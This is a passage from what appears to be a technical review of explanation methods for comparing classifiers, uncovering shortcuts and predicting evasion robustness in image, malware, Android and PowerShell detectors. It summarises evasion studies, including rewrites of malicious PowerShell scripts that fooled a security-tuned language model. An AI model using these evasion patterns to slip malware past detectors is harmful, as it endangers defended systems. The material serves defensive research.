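Nobody can inspect thousands of relevance maps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of one class into groups. It shrinks each map to a coarse grid, such as 20 by 20, and links it to the maps most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the matrix of these values, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. SpRAy then computes the eigenvalues of a normalised version of $L=D-W$. These count groups because, for any list of numbers $v$ with one entry per map,

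$$v^\top L v=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

The sum is zero only if every two linked maps have the same number, so there are as many zero eigenvalues as groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the analysis found four groups:

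- relevance on a horse and rider
- relevance on the tag in upright photographs
- relevance on the tag in wide photographs
- relevance on hurdles and other riding equipment

The network's horse maps formed a single group. The photographs themselves did too, so sorting the images would not have revealed the tag. Comparing accuracy class by class would not have revealed it either, because the two models' scores differ most on birds, dogs and sheep.

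SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the team had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software filled out wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes in flight this produced plain blue bands, and in one group of aeroplane maps the relevance lay on the bands. Bach and colleagues had also divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object by the average inside it, but this ratio did not expose the shortcut. The network's ratio for aeroplanes was one of the lowest of any class. Averaging over a whole class can hide a shortcut that affects only some of its images.

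To test the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the bands in several other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. Using several fillings helped separate the effect of plain blue from the effect of changing the edges at all.

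A person still has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut. A shortcut that affects every image of a class in the same way would produce only one group, so it can go undetected when using the eigenvalues.

### ModelDiff: comparing models by their training examples

Relevance maps work well for a tag that always sits in the same corner, but less well for features such as texture, which can appear anywhere in an image. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead compares models by the training examples that their predictions depend on. For a cat in an unusual pose, a model that relies on texture should depend on training images with similar fur, while a model that relies on shape should depend on images of animals in a similar pose.

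They describe each test image $x$ by a datamodel $\theta_x$, which resembles an explanation vector but has one value per training example instead of one per feature. To estimate it, they train many models, each on a random half $S'$ of the training set, and record how strongly each model favours the correct class for $x$. They then fit a linear model to the results:

$$\mathbb E[f(x,S')]\approx\theta_x\cdot\mathbf 1_{S'}$$

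Here $\mathbf 1_{S'}$ is a list with a 1 for each training example in $S'$ and a 0 for each of the others. The $i$-th value always refers to the same training example, so datamodels from different kinds of model can be compared directly.

The comparison of two training algorithms has five steps:

1. Scale every datamodel to length 1.
2. Subtract from the first algorithm's datamodel the part that points in the same direction as the second's: $\theta^{(1\setminus2)}=\theta^{(1)}-(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)})\,\theta^{(2)}$. The dot product is the cosine similarity of the two. If it is 0.6, the remainder has length $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$.
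3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these remainders vary most. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples that matters to the first algorithm but much less to the second.
4. For each direction, collect the test images whose remainders align with it best, and have a person look for what they have in common.
5. Add that feature to other images and measure how both sets of models respond.

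One case study used Living17, a dataset with 17 kinds of animal, to compare models trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. The models were 89% accurate with augmentation and 81% accurate without it. One of the directions picked out photographs of spiders on webs, which suggested that models trained with augmentation relied more on the web. To check this, Shah and colleagues laid a faint web pattern over test images of all kinds and averaged the results over 500 models of each type. Confidence that the image showed a spider rose by 11 to 15 percentage points in models trained with augmentation (the paper gives different figures in different places) and by 1 point in the others. Adding yellow dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points in models trained with augmentation and by 2 points in the others.

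This is much stronger evidence than a few edited photographs. The more accurate algorithm produced the models that relied more on the shortcut, so someone choosing by accuracy would have chosen the models that are easier to push towards "spider". It is less clear whether those models are easier to attack, because a rise of 11 points usually won't change the label.

Shah and colleagues define a distinguishing transformation as an edit to an input that consistently changes the output of one set of models but not the other. Adding a spider web to an image can fit this definition, and so can an evasion attack that fails to transfer. Shah and colleagues exclude such attacks because they want features that occur naturally and that people can recognise. ModelDiff can therefore miss the differences that an attacker would exploit.

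The method also requires training many models. On Living17 it used 120,000 per algorithm, although a tenth as many gave similar results. It needs the training data as well, so it can help a developer choose between training methods but can't help a buyer compare two finished detectors.

### Packing and certificates in malware detectors

Security datasets contain many potential shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists spurious correlations among the field's common pitfalls and recommends explanation methods for exposing them. For Windows malware, an obvious potential shortcut is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors pack their programs to hide the code, but ordinary developers also pack theirs to save space or protect their work. In typical datasets, a much larger share of the malware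 is packed than of the benign programs, so packing predicts the label.

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) studied malware detectors that inspect files without running them. They extracted decision rules with TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a small decision tree to imitate a black-box classifier. TRUSTEE fits many trees to samples of the data, selects one that imitates the classifier closely, and scores the importance of each feature in it. This produces one list of features for the whole model rather than an explanation vector for each input.

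They built six datasets of 8,792 files each. In each dataset, half the files were packed malware and half were harmless. The share of harmless files that were packed rose from 0% to 100% across the datasets, in steps of about 20 points. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on each dataset with different samples. They then examined the bytes around the top features to find out what those features were.

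In the first dataset, all the malware and none of the harmless files were packed. In four of the five runs, the top feature was a four-byte string that occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The string was a routine sequence of compiler-generated instructions. Packing hides such sequences, so the string mainly indicates that a file isn't packed.

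Balancing the data with some packed harmless files, to weaken the packing shortcut, led the detector to use another shortcut. Its top features became byte patterns from digital certificates. In the third dataset, the leading pattern in one run occurred in 61% of the unpacked harmless files, 67% of the packed harmless files and 4% of the malware. This pattern barely indicates whether a file is packed, but it does indicate whether a file is signed. Certificate patterns were still the top features when every file was packed.

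Mohammed and Zhang judge that at least 85% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. This figure depends on how they sorted the features by hand. Their treatment of certificates is debatable, since a valid signature is evidence of where a program came from, but a byte pattern shows only that certificate data is present, not that the signature is valid.

They then checked whether a second model, XGBoost, which combines hundreds of decision trees, relied on the same patterns. Certificate patterns again dominated in most of the datasets. The first dataset can't count as a replication, though, because the top features and importance scores reported for XGBoost match TabNet's to three decimal places in all five runs, which looks like a copying error.

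The evidence from a second collection of files, EMBER, is weaker. In two of three runs, a single feature received all the importance, and it was a different feature each time. Mohammed and Zhang interpret this as the same preference for superficial cues. However, a tree with only one feature may approximate poorly a classifier that is over 95% accurate, and they don't report how often the trees and the classifiers agreed. EMBER's features also don't include the byte patterns that mattered in the first collection, so the certificate shortcut could not have recurred in the same form.

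This study varied the training data, so it supports the claim that the mix of files determines which shortcut a detector learns. It didn't test whether a detector changes its verdict when someone packs a particular program. A detector that relies on the shortcut in the first dataset should raise false alarms on packed harmless programs and miss malware that isn't packed. The collection has 12,647 packed harmless files to test the first prediction, but no unpacked malware to test the second.

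An earlier project used TRUSTEE on network traffic with more success. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes four models whose extracted trees were identical at the top. All four models relied on a packet's time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far the packet can travel. This shortcut arose because the team had collected the data on a campus network where nearly all the machines that generated harmless traffic had the same value. A later round revealed a second shortcut, which all the models also shared. The team then changed how they collected the data and saw no obvious shortcuts in the trees.

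Comparing those four models with one another would have shown only that they agreed. When models learn from the same flawed data, highly similar explanations can mean that they share a weakness, and recognising the feature as a shortcut takes knowledge of the subject. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) uses such knowledge to rank two malware detectors by how much each relies on the empty space that compilers leave in a file. The ranking is meant to help decide which detector is more suitable for use. A buyer could use it, but only an actual attack would show whether the detector that relies less on this space is harder to evade.

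### A PowerShell classifier before and after fine-tuning

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) did end with an evasion test. It compared two language models as detectors of malicious scripts in PowerShell, a scripting language used mainly on Windows. Both were built from the same base model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general-purpose model, while Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct was trained further on cybersecurity text. Foundation-Sec's developers also trained it to follow instructions separately from Llama, so some differences between the two may not come from the security training.

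The main analysis used 293 pairs of scripts. Each pair contained one malicious and one harmless script that shared a suspicious command, so a classifier couldn't tell them apart by that command alone.

To explain the models' verdicts, Fetterman looked for the attention heads that carried the evidence of malice. Attention heads are components in each layer of a language model that bring in information from earlier in the text. Fetterman tested the candidate heads with two interventions. Patching replaces the activity of chosen heads on one script with their activity on the other script in the pair. Ablation switches the heads off. In Foundation-Sec, patching a route from one head in Layer 0 to three heads in Layer 12 cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 1.10 and flipped the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Switching off five heads in Layer 12 lowered the margin by 2.17.

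Llama worked in much the same way, using the same head in Layer 0 and a broader set of heads in Layer 12. Fine-tuning had therefore concentrated the existing detector in fewer heads, rather than creating a new one, and changed how the feed-forward blocks responded to the names of suspicious commands.

Fetterman replaced the model's internal representation of each command name with a neutral average. This usually lowered the model's confidence that the script was malicious. For one common download command, it lowered Llama's confidence margin by 1.60 but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13. This difference predicted that Foundation-Sec would have trouble when someone wrote that command differently.

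The evasion test used malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly, rewritten so that they still did the same thing.

| Kind of rewrite | Variants | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent commands and direct substitutions | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Commands reconstructed while the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changed capitalisation | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed all four variants that used another name for the download command. The prediction was right about the command, but the reason is less clear, because if removing the name makes the model more likely to flag the script as malicious, replacing it should do the same. Fetterman's explanation is that the new name also disturbs how the model uses the rest of the script. The heads in Layer 12 still carried the evidence of malice in the missed scripts, but feed-forward blocks before Layer 13 reversed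 its effect. The prediction was also incomplete, because 13 of the 19 misses involved a different command that the test on names had not identified.

Ordinary evaluation could not have found this weakness, because developers usually test a model on scripts from the same source as its training data, where commands mostly appear in their standard form. On 74 matched pairs of such scripts, Foundation-Sec scored 100% and Llama 95.3%. As in the spider web example, the higher-scoring model relied on the more exploitable shortcut.

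The result also suggests that comparing models by their internal parts can mislead. The two models relied on largely the same heads, yet none of the 19 rewrites that fooled Foundation-Sec fooled Llama. Part of the reason may be distance from the decision boundary, which a comparison of components doesn't measure. Llama's average margin on malicious scripts was 8.15, against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. If the two scales are comparable, a rewrite had to lower the margin by more than twice as much, on average, to change Llama's verdict.

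As a simple repair, Fetterman also instructed the model to judge each script by its overall purpose. Foundation-Sec then caught all four variants of the download command, but on 43 of the variants with changed capitalisation, its misses rose from 5 to 12. A defender who fixes a weakness found through explanations therefore needs to retest the model on every variant, including those it used to catch.

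## Android malware detectors: evenly spread relevance and resistance to attack

A shortcut is dangerous when a model relies heavily on one feature that an attacker can change. If a detector spreads its relevance over many features, an attacker should have to change many of them. A developer might then be able to pick the more robust of two detectors by comparing their explanation vectors, without running any attacks. Melis and colleagues tested this idea on Android malware and found correlations that are often strong, but most of them concern which apps are hard to disguise from a given detector rather than which detector is hard to fool.

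### What an attacker can change in an app

Drebin extracts its features from two files in each app. The manifest lists the permissions, hardware and components the app uses, and the system messages it responds to. The compiled code contains system calls and network addresses. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) reports that keeping only the 10,000 most informative features hardly affected accuracy on a collection of 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps.

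An attacker can usually add a feature easily. An extra permission doesn't interfere with what the app already does, and a network address can go in a method that the app never calls. A defender could analyse only code that the app can reach. The attacker would then have to edit code that runs, where mistakes can break the app.

Removing features is harder. Malware that sends text messages needs the permission to send them. An attacker can encrypt a network address or hide a system call, but the decryption code may also look suspicious, and Android shuts down apps whose calls are malformed.

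### How Sec-SVM bounds its weights

Drebin's original classifier is a linear SVM. Suppose an attacker changes $K$ of its features. Each change lowers the score by at most the absolute value of that feature's weight, so the average drop per change satisfies

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K}\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\le\max_j|w_j|,$$

where $|w_{(1)}|\ge|w_{(2)}|\ge\dots$ are the absolute weights in descending order. If the absolute weights of $d$ features add up to 1, the largest is somewhere between $1/d$, when all are equal, and 1, when a single feature has all the weight. Capping the largest weight therefore caps the damage that one change can do.

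Sec-SVM, the secure SVM that Demontis and colleagues built on this argument, solves the usual SVM problem with a lower and an upper bound on every weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\,w\cdot w+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\text{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\text{ub}}.$$

Tight bounds force the classifier to draw small amounts of evidence from many features instead of relying on a few very informative ones. The team chose the bounds by cross-validation, scoring each candidate on both accuracy and performance under simulated attacks.

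They then attacked both classifiers with full knowledge of the weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the standard SVM's detection rate dropped to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's dropped that far only after fifteen. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard SVM.

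In this experiment, Sec-SVM gave features typical of malware larger absolute weights than features typical of harmless apps, so attackers who could both add and remove features mostly removed them. Enough changes defeat any classifier of this kind, because no choice of weights can separate identical feature vectors. After many changes, the altered malware had almost the same vectors as harmless apps.

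A later study, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), produced working malicious apps instead of altered feature vectors. It rebuilt Sec-SVM by clipping the weights during training and found that this version performed somewhat worse than the standard SVM on unaltered apps, partly because its training was less effective. The attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malware, and it produced an evasive version of every malicious app in all four configurations that the study tried. Bounded weights can increase the number of additions needed for evasion, but they don't prevent it when the attacker can make enough of them.

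### Two measures of evenness and one of robustness

Sec-SVM needs access to the weights. Melis and colleagues extended the idea to explanation vectors, which exist for nonlinear models as well. They used two measures. For a vector $r$ with $d$ relevances, sorted so that $|r_{(1)}|\ge\dots\ge|r_{(d)}|$, the first is

$$E_1(r)=\frac{2}{d-1}\Big(d-\sum_{k=1}^{d}F(r,k)\Big),\qquad F(r,k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|r_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}|r_{(j)}|}.$$

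$F(r,k)$ is the share of all relevance that belongs to the top $k$ features. The second measure is simpler:

$$E_2(r)=\frac1d\cdot\frac{\sum_i|r_i|}{\max_i|r_i|}.$$

Take the relevances $(4,1,1,1,1)$, which add up to 8. The cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, and their sum is 3.75. Therefore

$$E_1=\tfrac24\,(5-3.75)=0.625,\qquad E_2=\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac84=0.4.$$

Both measures equal 1 if all relevances are equal. If one feature has all the relevance, $E_1$ is 0 and $E_2$ is $1/d$. $E_2$ depends only on the most relevant feature's share of the total relevance. That share is $1/(dE_2)$, or one half in this example. $E_1$ also depends on how relevance is distributed among the other features.

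Both values depend on which features one counts. Adding five features with zero relevance to the same app's list would lower $E_1$ from 0.625 to 0.28 and $E_2$ from 0.4 to 0.2. Comparing two detectors therefore requires counting features the same way for both.

To measure robustness, Melis and colleagues attack $n$ malicious apps, letting the attacker add up to $\varepsilon$ features, and record the classifier's loss $\ell_i$ on each altered app. They then compute

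$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D_\varepsilon,f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\ell_i}$$

and average it over different values of $\varepsilon$. The result is close to 1 if the classifier still confidently flags the altered apps and close to 0 if it confidently accepts them.

For example, suppose the SVM, whose loss is $\max(0,1-f(x'))$, gives an app a score of 2. If each added feature lowers the score by 1, the scores after one to four additions are 1, 0, −1 and −2. The losses are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the average of $e^{-\ell}$ is 0.39. If each addition lowers the score by only 0.5, the average is 0.74.

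This metric works well for comparing apps under one classifier but less well for comparing classifiers, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the second case, including the starting score, changes none of the verdicts but raises the metric from 0.74 to 0.84. The study also reports the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on that scale.

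### The correlations

Melis and colleagues trained five classifiers on two collections of Android apps, Drebin and Tesseract: logistic regression, ridge regression, the standard linear SVM, Sec-SVM, and SVM-RBF, an SVM with a curved boundary. Tesseract comes from a project on avoiding bias in how malware experiments select and date their samples. They averaged detection results over five runs and analysed the explanations of 1,000 malicious test apps from each collection.

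They also looked closely at two malware apps. One came from FakeInstaller, a family that poses as an installer and sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The other came from Plankton, a family that contacts a remote server and downloads further code. For both apps, an attacker had to add more features to evade the classifiers with more even Gradient\*Input explanations. These two apps are illustrations, and the correlations over many apps are better evidence.

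The table gives the Pearson correlation between each app's evenness and its robustness.

| Classifier and explanation method | Drebin $E_1$ | Drebin $E_2$ | Tesseract $E_1$ | Tesseract $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Gradient\*Input | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Ridge, Gradient\*Input | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SVM, Gradient\*Input | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Sec-SVM, Gradient\*Input | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
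| SVM-RBF, Gradient\*Input | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| SVM-RBF, Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| SVM-RBF, plain Gradient | 0.04 | 0.68 | −0.78 | −0.58 |

Melis and colleagues conclude that evenness is strongly connected to robustness with Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients, but that the plain Gradient is unreliable. The claim of a strong connection is fair for Drebin but too generous for Tesseract. A correlation of 0.10 means that evenness accounts for 1% of the variation in robustness, and even the standard SVM's 0.31 leaves about 90% unexplained.

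The two methods also provide less independent support than it seems. For linear models, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline is the same as Gradient\*Input, so the two methods give identical results for four of the five classifiers and can differ only for SVM-RBF.

The plain Gradient of a linear model is the same for every app, so its evenness cannot correlate with resistance to attack. For SVM-RBF, the correlation changes sign between the two collections. On Tesseract, the apps with the most even gradients were generally the easiest to disguise, so using evenness as a measure of safety would have ranked the apps backwards. On Drebin, $E_1$ was useless, while $E_2$ did as well as it did for the standard SVM.

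The paper's text reports p-values below 0.01 on Tesseract for both recommended methods in all cases, but its table gives weaker thresholds for most of the ridge results and some of the SVM results. The p-values also seem to come from about 100 of the 1,000 apps, the number shown in the plots. SVM-RBF's correlation of 0.04 has a reported p-value of 0.709, which fits a sample of about 100. With 1,000 apps, the p-value would be about 0.2. In a sample of 100, a correlation of 0.10 or more in either direction arises by chance about a third of the time.

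### Hard apps and hard detectors

Each of these correlations compares apps under the same classifier, so it shows whether apps with more even explanations are harder to disguise. A developer choosing between detectors wants to know whether the detector with more even explanations is harder to evade, and it might not be, even if every correlation in the table were 1.

For linear detectors, it is possible to work out where the correlation comes from. An attacker who may add $\varepsilon$ features picks the absent ones with the most negative weights. If $N_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of these features, the lowest score the attacker can reach is

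$$f(x)-\sum_{i\in N_\varepsilon(x)}|w_i|.$$

Malware rarely contains the features that help an attacker most. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments on the standard SVM, the five features that the attack changed most often were each present in at most 3.5% of malicious apps. Almost every malicious app lacks them, so the sum is about the same for all apps. Most of the difference in robustness between two apps must then come from $f(x)$, the score before the attack.

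Within a linear detector, evenness can therefore predict robustness mainly to the extent that it predicts the starting score. It plausibly does, because an app with many suspicious features tends to have a high score, and its relevance is also spread over many features. But the detector already computes the score, so the useful test would check whether evenness still predicts robustness among apps with the same score.

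Another problem with Gradient\*Input here is that it gives no relevance to the features the attacker will add. Suppose two linear detectors, C and D, both have $b=-4$, and an app has five features.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the five present features | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 each |
| $E_1$ and $E_2$ of these relevances | 0.625 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 |
| Weights of ten absent features | −1 each | one −5, nine 0 |
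| Score before the attack | 4 | 4 |
| Additions needed to evade | 5 | 1 |

D's explanations are perfectly even, but adding one feature is enough to fool it. The plain Gradient also covers absent features, and its $E_2$ over all fifteen features ranks the detectors correctly, at 0.30 for C and 0.17 for D. So although the plain Gradient is the same for every app under a linear model, it may still help to distinguish linear models from each other.

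Melis and colleagues also compared classifiers, using the average detection rate under attacks that add 1 to 50 features. Evenness from Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients again correlated with robustness, with p-values mostly below 0.01, but evenness from the plain Gradient correlated poorly. This comparison is much closer to the developer's question, and its results are evidence against the idea that the plain Gradient works better for comparing models.

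But there were only five kinds of classifier, and training each one several times shows whether its result is stable but doesn't add new kinds. One of them, Sec-SVM, has bounds on its weights because earlier work had found that this makes it more even and more robust, so its position was no surprise. The probability of evenness ranking the other four in exactly the right order by luck is $1/4!$, or about 4%. A more convincing study would train dozens of detectors that nobody had designed to be even, and check whether evenness predicts their detection rates under attack better than their clean scores or largest negative weights do.

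Until then, the evidence supports evenness as a quick way to decide which detectors to attack first. Melis and colleagues go further and suggest that engineers could use it to select the most resistant of many models without simulating attacks. They limit this suggestion to sparse attacks on features that are either present or absent.

### Detectors that additions can't fool

An attacker who can only add features can lower a linear detector's score only by adding features with negative weights. If the detector has no negative weights, additions can't lower its score, however uneven its positive weights are. Detectors whose score never decreases when features are added are called monotone, and they are robust to additions by construction.

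The drawback is reduced accuracy, because evidence that an app is harmless can no longer lower its score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%. Their design, MalSets, is meant to avoid this loss.

A linear detector adds up the weights of an app's features, so enough harmless features can cancel out the malicious ones. MalSets converts each feature to a list of numbers with a text encoder and a small network, then keeps only the largest value in each position across these lists. An added feature can raise these maximums but never lower them. The last stage turns the maximums into a score. Only this stage has to be monotone, so the earlier stages can still learn complicated patterns.

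The text encoder also lets MalSets use strings that weren't in its training data. This is a big advantage on Android. In the collection that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period didn't occur in the training year. In tests with five families of attack, including ones with full access to the model, no attack evaded MalSets. It also had the highest F1 score under attack of the detectors compared.

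The study doesn't cover attackers who remove or obfuscate features. Evenness could still matter against them, because a detector that depends on one revealing system call may miss the malware if the attacker hides that call.

### Why evenness doesn't help against dense attacks

The case for evenness assumes that the attacker makes a few large changes, as in an $L_1$ attack. Spreading the same total weight more evenly limits the damage from such an attack but makes no difference to an $L_\infty$ attack, which changes every feature.

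Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) show in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that, under mild conditions, training an SVM to withstand worst-case noise is equivalent to training it normally with a penalty on its weights that depends on the type of noise. For sparse ($L_1$) noise, the penalty is the largest absolute weight, which leads to even weights. For $L_2$ noise, it is the length of the weight vector, as in a standard SVM. For $L_\infty$ noise, it is the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero and so makes the weights very uneven. How even the weights should be therefore depends on the attack. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also links sparse weights to robustness against $L_\infty$ attacks on linear classifiers.

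The same team tested this on handwritten digits, treating 9s as malicious and 8s as legitimate. In their example, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight resisted a sparse attack better than the standard SVM did, but resisted an $L_2$ attack less well.

Their experiment on PDF malware is closer to the Android case, because the attacker could only add keywords. They introduced an SVM that penalizes both the largest weight and the sum of the absolute weights. It withstood the attack better than the standard SVM even though its $E_2$ was lower. Demontis and colleagues explain that $E_2$ treats all changes alike, whereas this attacker could only increase feature values, and they recommend designing separate measures for particular kinds of attack. They consider the problem negligible for tuning their classifiers, but it is more serious for someone using $E_2$ to rank finished classifiers.

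Neural networks for images are an even clearer example. Adversarial training with $L_\infty$ attacks makes them more robust to such attacks, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) found that it also concentrates relevance on fewer features. The paper presents this as an advantage because short explanations are easier to read.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, tried to spread the input gradients of adversarially trained networks more evenly over the pixels. They added a term to the training objective that rewards cosine similarity between the network's gradient and that of an ordinary network. This should change how the gradient is distributed without changing its overall size.

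They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient $G$, which economists use to measure income inequality. It carries the same information as $E_1$, because $E_1=1-\frac{d}{d-1}G$, which is approximately $1-G$ for an image with many pixels. The table lists their results, converted to $E_1$ this way, for a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Gradient size is the sum of the absolute gradient values, relative to the sum under ordinary training.

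| Training | $E_1$ of the gradient | Gradient size | Accuracy | Accuracy under dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 100% | 87.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.07 | 1.9% | 70.7% | 33.3% |
| Adversarial, with the added term | 0.31 | 2.0% | 72.2% | 31.2% |

The network with the most even gradient was the only one with no resistance to the attack. Making the adversarially trained network's gradient more than four times as even changed its resistance by only 2 points. Gradient size explains both results, because it determines how much an $L_\infty$ attack can lower the score when changes to the input are small.

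The added evenness did help against concentrated changes. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the pixels with the highest relevance, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of around 70%, compared with around 10% for the more even version. On CIFAR-100, however, which has much smaller images, adversarially trained networks were less even than ordinary ones but resisted this noise better. Gradient size also affects resistance to sparse changes, so evenness is only informative when comparing models with gradients of similar size.

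Melis and colleagues had proposed training malware detectors with an evenness penalty as future work. The image results suggest that such a penalty can work in a neural network with little loss of accuracy, but random noise on important pixels is a much weaker test than an attacker who changes the most damaging features.

### Do attacks change the features that explanations mark as relevant?

Evenly spread relevance can help predict resistance to attack only if relevance shows which features an attack exploits. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) examined this link by attacking classifiers, explaining each decision on the altered input, and checking whether the features the attack had changed now counted in favour of the wrong answer.

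Suppose an attacker adds ten features to a malicious program and the detector classifies it as harmless. If, according to the explanation, six of those features push the detector towards "harmless", three push it towards "malware" and one has no influence, the attack has a precision of 0.6 and an error of 0.3. Amich and Eshete called a successful attack highly correlated if its precision was above 0.5.

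The experiments used three datasets. CuckooTrace contains 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malware, described by 1,549 features of their behaviour when run. EMBER contains features extracted from Windows programs without running them, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The explanations came from LIME for the malware detectors and from SHAP for the digit classifier. The attacker knew the features but not the model, and kept changing features until the predicted label changed.

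On average over eight models, 55% of the attacked inputs were highly correlated, and 36% of the changes pushed towards the correct label. The highly correlated share varied widely by dataset, at about 96% for the two EMBER models but only 41% on average for the five CuckooTrace models.

In a second experiment, the attacker looked at explanations first and changed only features that supported the correct label.

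| Model | Accuracy under first attack | Changes in the wrong direction | Accuracy under guided attack | Changes in the wrong direction, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 6.1% | 33.0% | 0% | 14.2% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 21.8% | 38.9% | 0% | 6.0% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 18.6% | 60.7% | 0% | 51.3% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 7.8% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
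| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 16.3% | 54.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| EMBER, boosted trees | 56.1% | 7.5% | 27.2% | 2.7% |
| EMBER, neural network | 12.1% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| MNIST, neural network | 33.1% | 49.4% | 24.7% | 43.4% |

The guided attack did better against every model, lowering accuracy by an average of 13 points. This is the best evidence in the study that explanations identify features worth attacking, because it measures the effect on the classifier's decisions. LIME and SHAP therefore give an attacker useful information even when the attacker can't see inside the model.

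The low overlap in the first experiment is weaker evidence of a gap between relevance and vulnerability. An attacker who doesn't know the model will make many useless changes, and the attack still succeeds if enough useful ones flip the label. LIME's errors also count as errors of the attack. The logistic regression model would have allowed a check, because the signs of its weights show exactly which changes help the attacker.

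The measure was misleading for the random forest. Amich and Eshete judged it the most robust of the CuckooTrace models to individual changes, because 60.7% of the changes in the first attack pointed in the wrong direction. Yet the guided attack fooled it every time, even though LIME still classified half of the changes as counterproductive. Either the changes worked in combinations that a linear explanation can't represent, or LIME described this forest badly. Either way, a developer who relied on the explanations would have overestimated how hard the forest was to evade.

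## LIME-based distances: detecting copied models and predicting transfer

LIME can be wrong about which features matter to a model and still help compare two models, as long as it probes both in the same way. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned LIME explanations into a distance between models, called Zest, and used it to look for stolen models. *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) measured whether attacks transfer better between models that are closer by this distance. On average they do, but the relationship is strong for some targets and absent for others.

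### How Zest computes a distance

Older measures of how much two models differ compare either their weights or their predictions. Nearly identical weights lead to nearly identical predictions, but models with different architectures don't have directly comparable weights. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that distances between weights can be meaningless even when the architectures match. For example, reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its list of weights but not its behaviour. Comparing predictions works for any pair of models, but the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

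Zest compares the coefficients of LIME's linear models instead:

1. Choose $N$ reference images from the training data. The default is 128.
2. Run LIME on each image, using 1,000 copies with random patches masked. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, names Quickshift as the algorithm that divides the images into patches.
3. For each image $n$, keep the vector $w_n(f)$ of LIME coefficients, one per patch, for model $f$.
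4. Join these vectors into one long vector, the model's signature: $s(f)=(w_1(f),\dots,w_N(f))$.
5. Compute the cosine distance between the two signatures, $1-\cos(s(f),s(g))$.

Each coefficient refers to the same patch of the same image in both signatures, so Zest can compare models with different architectures. Like LIME, it needs only queries, so anyone who can send images to a model and read its scores can compute a signature. This takes 128,000 queries with the default settings.

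Joining the vectors before taking the cosine isn't the same as averaging the cosines of the individual images, because

$$\cos(s(f),s(g))=\frac{\sum_n\|w_n(f)\|\,\|w_n(g)\|\cos\big(w_n(f),w_n(g)\big)}{\|s(f)\|\,\|s(g)\|}.$$

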